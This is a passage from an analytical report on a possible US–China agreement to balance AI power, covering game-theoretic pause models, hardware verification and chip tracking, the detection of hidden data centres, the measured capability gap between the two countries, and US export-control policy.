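Their formulas give the following results when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what winning requires. Two equal states can sustain a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, the laggard will agree to pause only if catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With the same lead but a ratio of 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the laggard races in the hope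 of overtaking it.

The leader is more willing to accept a pause because a pause preserves its lead. In Gan's model of a pause, if the leader's expected share of control after a contested race rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the laggard has less to gain from cooperating, and the last date at which the agreement can hold moves from month 19 to month 3. The leader may reject an agreement that removes its lead, and the laggard may reject one that makes the lead permanent, so negotiators would have to find terms in between. Such terms are easier to find when the gap is smaller.

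### Verification or enforced rules?

The design of the agreement affects both *w* and *d*. Under a verification-only agreement, a state can break the limits at any time, but once its rival finds out, the rival can do the same. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep *w* fairly close to 0.5.

The weakness of such an agreement is that it could collapse suddenly. Both states would have large data centres with no locks on them, and could use them for forbidden training as soon as trust failed. The resulting race might be more dangerous than one that had never stopped. In the model, that extra danger helps to deter cheating before a collapse, though it has no benefit afterwards. If *w* is 0.6 and *d* rises to 0.2, cheating is worth only 0.72.

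Under an enforced ruleset, a state could leave openly only by building chips without the device, which would give the others time to react. The danger is that a state secretly finds a way around the locks. Its rival's chips would stay bound while its own were free, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. With *w* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.1, cheating is worth 1.215.

How quickly a cheating state gains an advantage depends on how the locks fail. If it had to open each device by hand, its advantage would grow slowly, but a software flaw might free huge numbers of chips at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding such a flaw. Its chance of finding one within five years is then 41 per cent. The ruleset would look stable until that happened, and the rival might not know when it had.

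Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as verification is reliable. The exception is a case in which a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, within perhaps hours of breaking the rules. Retaliation would then come too late, and only a lock would help. In April 2025 they did not find this case particularly plausible.

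Their preference is a problem for a balance of power guarantee. Of the two designs, only a ruleset can assure the laggard about the leader's future conduct, but a hidden flaw in it could produce the sudden lead that the laggard fears. Aarne and Petrie suggest a mixed agreement in which chips block the most dangerous kinds of training and states share test results for other powerful models. The locks would then apply only to actions that leave no time to respond.

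### Do other models support the conclusion?

In most of the other formal work, too, cooperation depends on how the shared danger compares with the reward for coming first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a simple condition for cooperation. The first country to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates by neglecting safety, both suffer a harm *c*. A careful country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. A country therefore benefits from accelerating against a careful rival only if its expected gain, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is larger than *c*.

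If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. With *c* at 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With *c* at 2, both can stay careful if each trusts the other to do the same. The second case matches the stag hunt in Aarne and Petrie's model, although Abraham and colleagues give the losing country a positive payoff.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result. It assumes that states care about their own capability minus some multiple of their rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The paper also treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one. A government that expected both at the same time would have more reason to pause.

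Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can continuously speed up or slow down, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or advance at the pace of safety research. At high risk, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, which is more hopeful than a stag hunt, where mutual racing is always an equilibrium.

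Secrecy also weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms can hide new capabilities for six months, and safety advances at half of a firm's top speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. They suggest having outside evaluators track models before release.

Governments might also find it harder to restrain their companies than themselves. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build AGI if the market is large enough, even when achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

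### Do repetition and retaliation help?

Cooperation is often easier when rivals meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat of punishment can sustain cooperation on AI if AGI still seems far away. In their repeated game, two countries earn ordinary returns from AI each round until AGI arrives, and both accelerate permanently after either cheats.

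In the earlier example with *c* at 1, a single round leads to a race. If the game is repeated, each country might earn 0.5 per round if both are careful, 0.3 if both accelerate, and 0.6 if it accelerates alone. With these payoffs, cooperation holds if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but fails if the chance is 90 per cent, because the threat of future punishment deters little when the game is likely to end soon. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain if states made it early.

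*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry less stable, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. The contrast with Abraham and colleagues' view of repetition suggests that it helps only if punishing a cheat does not itself give the punisher a reason to attack.

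The threat to retaliate also has to be credible. Aarne and Petrie assume that a state always responds to cheating by racing. That makes sense if losing is worth nothing to the state, but a government that thought a two-way race would probably destroy everyone might prefer to let its rival win. In Gan's main example, where a race between two states has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, restarting development is worthwhile, so the threat is credible. Even a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is then enough to deter cheating, though a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

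When Gan instead uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than respond to cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. By the eleventh month, however, growing stocks of chips have made adequate monitoring too expensive. Fear of catastrophe therefore helps an agreement only up to a point, because a leader who fears a race too much cannot credibly threaten to respond.

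How much governments fear a catastrophe is the least certain input. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters from experts, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of attention, but they do not show whether a government that believed it was winning would give up an 80 per cent chance of success to avoid a 17 per cent chance of disaster.

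## Could rivals trust the hardware and catch cheating?

The longer a state can cheat before its rivals notice, the more it gains. To catch cheating quickly, governments would have to trust that the devices on each other's chips work as designed. They would also need a fairly complete picture of the world's AI chips, including those without devices.

### Who designs the device?

Governments would have to agree on a design that none of them suspects of containing hidden features. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could review existing designs, develop a new one together, or combine parts from opposing blocs.

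Reviewing the security processors that companies already sell for other purposes would be quickest. However, those companies design for weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service, and they hurry to release chips before their competitors do. They also tend to build the security features so deeply into their own products that other manufacturers could not easily copy them. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which publishes the design of a security chip, avoid most of these problems, but reviewers could still miss a deliberately planted weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

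In a joint project, engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to colleagues looking for an ulterior motive. This would probably be slow, but it would make a planted weakness much harder to hide.

If the two sides could not work together, each could make its own guarantee processor. The device would pass everything through both processors and lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one bloc's processor could not produce a false certificate, because the other processor's output would differ. Third countries could rely on the result too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. Aarne and Petrie think the duplication would be acceptable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent. But either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. The three-processor arrangement described earlier would solve this, if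 the blocs could agree on who makes the third.

### Why a case is harder to check than code

Software and processor logic can have exact specifications. Reviewers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and a second team can repeat the proof. No comparable method exists for the secure enclosure. Its strength depends on materials, assembly quality, and attackers' tools, which the designer may not know about. Tests can show only that the enclosure resisted the attacks testers tried.

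In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware, and the makers had published little about how the physical protection works. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest adapting existing software and processor designs and jointly developing a new enclosure. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. American engineers would then have a strong incentive to make the enclosures around Chinese chips as strong as possible, and vice versa. This approach would not work for guarantee processors, because a bloc that built them for the other side could hide a way to switch off the other side's chips.

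Naci Cankaya of MIRI thinks researchers should largely give up on processors that both rivals trust. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft (which MIRI also published as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*), points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips.

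Under Cankaya's alternative, each side would trust only its own processors. Optical splitters would copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and simple monitors would turn the copy into hashes, short codes that commit the owner to what the data was without revealing it. The rival would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and require the owner to load the matching data into a secure computing facility on site. There, machines trusted by different sides would check one another and release an agreed result. Both governments would have to inspect the optical parts, but those contain no logic that could hide a program.

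Cankaya wants equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the monitored hardware's cost. It would still need cameras, sensors or guards around it. This looks like a better route to early verification than waiting for a perfect device. But it would not give anyone a veto, because the monitors record what the chips do and cannot stop them.

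### From the factory to the data centre

A trustworthy design is useless if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states, or both oversee each stage of a device's life.

| Stage | How a state might cheat | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Alter the guarantee processor's circuits | Machines that need an international official's approval to make a different design; observers from each bloc |
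| Testing | Let a bad batch through | Independent testers, with chips sent to them at random |
| Shipping | Open, swap or divert devices | Packaging that shows tampering; random allocation of devices to buyers |
| Registration | Move devices to a secret site | A register of each device's owner and, ideally, its location |
| Inspection | Tamper with devices after installation | Random visits, cameras, and logs of when each device was switched off |

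An attacker would have to corrupt the factory's machines without the observers noticing, steer the bad chips to a corrupt tester despite the random allocation, and hope nobody picked one for closer study. Aarne and Petrie would publish these procedures, since the states most likely to attack the system would know them anyway. They would also reward outsiders, including intelligence agencies, for finding vulnerabilities. They expect even imperfect procedures to make production a harder target than the finished devices.

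Ansari considers supply-chain interference the more serious threat from a state, because one altered design can spread through a whole production run, while opening and modifying chips one at a time does not scale. Both views could be right, since Ansari describes what a state could do to an ordinary supply chain, while Aarne and Petrie assume one with many foreign observers.

### What sampling would catch

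Before the devices went to buyers, testers would take a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000. They would try to make each sampled device misbehave, check that it disabled itself when attacked, and compare detailed images of its chip with the design. If a state slips *n* compromised chips into production and testers sample a fraction *p*, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

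With 1,000 bad chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63 per cent, if testers recognise every bad chip they sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If testers imaged one in ten, and only imaging could reveal the flaw, the effective sampling rate would be one in 10,000. The last column of the table shows the effect.

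| Compromised chips | Chance of detection if every test reveals the flaw | Chance if only imaging reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

Secret large-scale training needs thousands of chips, and each compromised chip gives testers another chance to detect the cheating. A state that used 10,000 compromised chips, the number in the earlier example of a training run, would almost certainly be caught if the tests were good. But stealing a model may take only one compromised chip, and testing one chip in every 1,000 would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

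Random allocation protects better against theft, since the thief cannot be sure that the bad chip will arrive where the thief needs it. But a thief could also attack a chip it already owns rather than one in the factory, and production tests would never detect that attack.

A leader that expected the laggard to steal its models would refuse to share them through controlled deployment. That refusal would harm the balance of power, whereas the theft itself might not be disastrous, since it would narrow the gap. Sharing models therefore requires stronger enclosures than capping large training runs does.

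### Chips that go missing

Inspectors can only examine devices they can find. Aarne and Petrie think states could do without a register of devices only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and no other chips were a concern. They do not expect these conditions to hold when states first rely on the system.

Even with a register, a state could report chips as broken or lost and then open them in secret. A state that wrote off 1 per cent of a million chips in a year would have 10,000 to experiment on or put in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted facility destroy failed devices and that owners be required to explain any period when a device was switched off. Operating licences would also help, because the other states could refuse to renew the licence of a chip missing from its registered site.

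Accidental faults would complicate verification. If one device in 10,000 wrongly reported tampering each year, a fleet of a million would raise 100 false alarms a year. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating, but that if they ignored faults, a cheat could pass off tampering as one. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm and how much the owner must reveal at each step.

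### Chips outside the system

Even if every new AI chip carried a device, existing chips would still lack one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records, after which engineers could add devices to some older chips and inspectors could watch the rest. They expect high coverage because a fairly small number of companies own most of the chips. But they don't expect proof that no government has a secret data centre, because a government could make companies it controls falsify their records.

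Chips that smugglers already have would need separate tracking. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests watching repair shops and the black market, and running sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

Consumer chips are another gap. The best gaming chips are not much weaker than data-centre chips for AI work, but Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. A state or large company would have to buy so many that the purchases would be obvious, and governments could tax fast network connections on consumer chips to make them less useful in clusters. The exemption would let criminals obtain small amounts of computing power, but it would matter little between major powers.

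A state with its own chip plants could also make chips without the device. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret plant for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. It would be easier to under-report the output of a known plant, so inspectors would have to count chips as they left the production line. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering the manufacturing equipment. A state could still openly abandon the agreement, but its rivals would see it happen.

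### How large a data centre could a state hide?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres are easy to see from above, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a data centre would have to be to blend in with its surroundings. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

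| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every one below that size. Smaller sites are also harder to single out because there are far more buildings like them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

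Those figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single public analysis, and they acknowledge that concealment has received too little study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

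Chip records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million. Hiding a million chips in one place would be very hard because they need so much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a million would need 1,300 MW. Epoch AI's highest figure for any AI data centre it knows of is 1,037 MW. Power for 100,000 chips would be easier to conceal, since some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce as much.

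Putting a secret data center underwater would probably not help a state hide it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that a cheat would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as ordinary industry. A state could also split a training run across many small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that combining several detection methods would make this very hard to keep secret.

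The danger from a hidden site depends on what the agreement limits. At the chip speeds used in the earlier example, 100,000 hidden chips could exceed a training cap of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two weeks, and 10,000 could do it in about five months, so a low cap on training is quite vulnerable. An agreement that let both states run very large data centres would be more robust. Epoch AI puts the largest known site at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 hidden chips would add only 9 per cent to the computing power of a state with one such site. This is an advantage of aiming for balance instead of a near-total halt, although better chips will let a state fit more computing power into a building of the same size.

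Besides satellite searches, Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for front companies and for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. They point to nuclear precedents, including the undeclared Syrian reactor that Israel discovered and bombed in 2007. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. They would check the plans of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

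These methods can reinforce each other. If satellites, informants and electricity records each had an even chance of exposing a site, and their failures were unrelated, the site would have a one in eight chance of staying hidden. A state that had prepared for all three would probably have a better chance of hiding it.

More searching would also worsen the trade-off Coe and Vaynman found between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. Limiting the checks can lead to demands for more of them, according to an article in War on the Rocks, because the limits leave doubts that domestic opponents of the agreement can exploit.

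### How ready is the technology?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Mechanisms rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and those rated speculative have no clear path to construction. The table lists the mechanisms that matter most for a balance of power.

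| Mechanism | Use in a balance of power | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Checking declared sites and devices | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Finding large data centres | Currently deployable for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Counting each state's chips | Near-term |
| Location checks | Showing that chips stay where states declared them | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
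| FLOP counting on the chip | Capping training runs | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Verifying how a state trained a model | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG certificates | Proving compliance without revealing secrets | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Enforcing rules and licences | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic control | Vetoing another state's training run | Speculative |

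Most of the mechanisms that are ready can help states find and count chips, but the ones that would prove what a chip had computed, or stop it, are not ready. The readiness ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so secret government projects may be further ahead. Inspection may also be less ready than its rating implies. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose strictest level, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware, is not yet feasible.

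On the timetable given earlier, on-chip controls would be in wide use by 2032 at the earliest. By then, new chip plants and better methods of distributed training may have weakened the control that governments now have through a few manufacturers. Ansari estimates that this would happen in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. The deadline would be less strict for an agreement that both Washington and Beijing wanted, because each could order its own manufacturers to comply.

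FlexHEG's designers are more optimistic about the engineering. Petrie and colleagues, as quoted by Ansari, are confident that some version is feasible, but say high physical security "could take several years" and early versions may have to compromise on it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a case that only shows evidence of tampering could be ready for use within one to three years, and that a full programme by outside engineers would cost $10 million to $100 million.

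Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could get round the chip-based methods until research advances substantially. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, build unguarded hardware that can fully resist a highly capable state. These judgements are largely compatible, because building a working device in a few years is much easier than showing that a rival's best engineers cannot defeat it. Nobody has yet tested a complete system against such a team.

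The security record of commercial chips supports the critics. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the security features of widely sold processors, including some meant to protect a program from the machine's owner. A state could spend months attacking its own chips with expert staff and equipment. Security good enough for a bank or a cloud customer is therefore too weak to be a treaty's only safeguard.

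The hardware may still be useful as one safeguard among several. Petrie and Aarne argue that a device is secure enough if breaking it costs more than most states would gain. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that still made cheating less attractive. This is a poor example for their case, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Ansari prefers the nuclear inspectors' standard, which requires tampering to leave evidence that someone can find later.

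That standard is enough for verification but not for locks such as vetoes and automatic caps. Those would need hardware that can hold out against a state that no longer cares about being caught cheating. A balance of power agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, chip registers, guarded monitors and informants.

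## How large is the gap between the United States and China, and what do the two governments want?

Even an agreement that relied on inspections and chip registers would need terms both governments could accept, and those terms depend on how far apart the two countries are in AI. On the more careful tests of 2026, China's best public models were about four to eight months behind the American ones, and they may have fallen further behind since the autumn. The gap in computing power is much wider.

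### The best public models

Some estimates compare test scores directly, while others measure how long ago the best American model had the ability that a Chinese model has now. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the second method in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as does Epoch AI. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a similar estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

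The direct comparisons come from Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, and from Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by Inc. Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
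|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Release dates of American and Chinese models with equal overall scores | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in Business Today | Scores of the top models | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | About 6 months |
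| July 2026 | AISI, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Autumn 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in Inc. Russia | Benchmark scores | About 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Scores on an overall index | 65 points to 47 |

The same two models can be 3 per cent apart on one measure and six months apart on another. On CAISI's scale, a model that is 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a hard task half the time, the stronger one solves it 91 per cent of the time. But if the weaker model solves an easy task 95 per cent of the time, the stronger one solves it 99.5 per cent of the time, so the two look almost equal.

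CAISI's results show this effect. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers also can't train their models on the questions in a private test. The estimates in months are therefore a better guide than the percentages. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two rivals, but the British figures are broadly similar.

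The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test, as Kimi K3 shows. Artificial Analysis ranked the model, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, third in the world. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI". But when the British and American institutes tested its hacking skills, Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models took full control in 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By mid-September, newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology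 gap with US* (2026).

None of these tests covers models that developers keep for their own use. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider than the table shows, and those models may already be speeding up American research.

### Compute, chips and armed forces

The gap in compute is harder to measure but almost certainly larger. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if Chinese owners held all of the remaining 29 per cent, American owners would have at least 2.4 times as much. The true ratio must be higher, because the 29 per cent also includes every other owner.

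Estimates for individual models suggest a wide gap too. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> it estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though it labels both figures speculative.

Chinese developers have done well with less training compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, an eleventh of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. On Epoch AI's capability index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. A training cap of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have blocked GPT-5 and Grok 4 but neither of the Chinese models, so at today's levels it would restrict only the American side.

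China's own chips are far behind Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, 17.5 to 25 times as many as the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. The gap is smaller, about 5 to 1, in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which often limits inference.

China could compensate by making more chips. In September 2025, Transformer mentioned reports that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this electricity helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

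There is no comparable measure of military adoption. As of January 2026, Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its Claude model was running on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Some smuggled American chips have reached Chinese military research institutions, according to a US senator's office quoted in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Neither fact shows how well either country's forces use AI. This gap in the evidence is serious because a government deciding whether its deterrent is safe would care more about its rival's armed forces than about its rival's AI test scores.

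### Are tighter US controls slowing Chinese developers?

For years Chinese developers could get round US export controls by renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close this loophole. A week later, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

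Tom's Hardware cites signs that the pressure is having an effect. Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months.

That figure is a projection. It takes Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind and adds an allowance for the new restrictions. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months as a general gap, but that estimate appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measures only cyber skills.

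The delayed releases and idle servers suggest that the controls are slowing at least some Chinese developers. The index scores of 65 and 47 are weaker evidence, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, American companies had just released stronger models, and a rule issued in mid-November could hardly have weakened models that Chinese developers had already trained. The size of the slowdown will become clear only as Chinese developers release more models over the next few months.

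Access to American models may matter as much as access to chips. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models into their own. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with the defences American companies have added.

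If the accusation is even partly right, the gap has stayed small because of access that American companies can withdraw. China would then have more reason to want the guaranteed use of the leader's models that the sharing schemes would provide.

### What Washington wants

President Trump opposes slowing down and wants the United States to stay ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." Yet in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau and colleagues note. That is about 4 per cent of the number of frontier chips Epoch AI counts worldwide. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped selling H200s to China.

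Smugglers supply some of the rest. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months of 2025. Smugglers usually import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and send them on.

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop this. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

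The Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a location check of the kind described earlier, a company's own attestation, or a periodic inspection. The original bill set a 180-day deadline, and the committee's version allows a year. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips away before the inspectors came. The law could produce a worldwide system of location checks or little more than extra paperwork, depending on what the department chooses.

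In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. On 30 November the company said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits.

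Two other bills in the defence package would restrict supply more directly. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would be permanent. The act also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. The Match Act would limit sales of chip-making equipment, including machines from ASML.

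All of these measures support an American lead. The location checks would cover chips that leave the United States but not the much larger number that stay there, and only the US government would see the results. A balance of power would require each government to see where the other's chips are, including those made by Huawei.

Signed chip identities, trusted servers for measuring distance and routine audits would still help states maintain a shared register. If the Act passes, manufacturers and inspectors will also gain experience of running such a system on a large scale. But a treaty would need stronger security than catching smugglers does, and the Act includes no way to count FLOP or enforce a jointly agreed limit.

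### The case for keeping the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies first, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some global coordination that includes China. Until then, he argues, the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that have accepted no such limits will overtake them.

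If the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed, the gap would shrink by half a month every month, and China would catch up in 14 months. With a 12-month American lead, catching up would take 24 months. It might take longer in practice, since Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to learn from.

Amodei also fears what an authoritarian government would do with the most powerful AI. In a January 2026 essay, he named mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and swarms of autonomous weapons among the tools such governments could use against their own citizens. On this view, preserving a balance of power would preserve the Chinese government's ability to do these things.

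Another strength of the argument is that a lead does not depend on Beijing's honesty or on hardware that nobody has built. If negotiations fail, the United States is still ahead. As discussed earlier, a follower with less compute is also easier to deter from cheating, and a steady imbalance can be as peaceful as parity.

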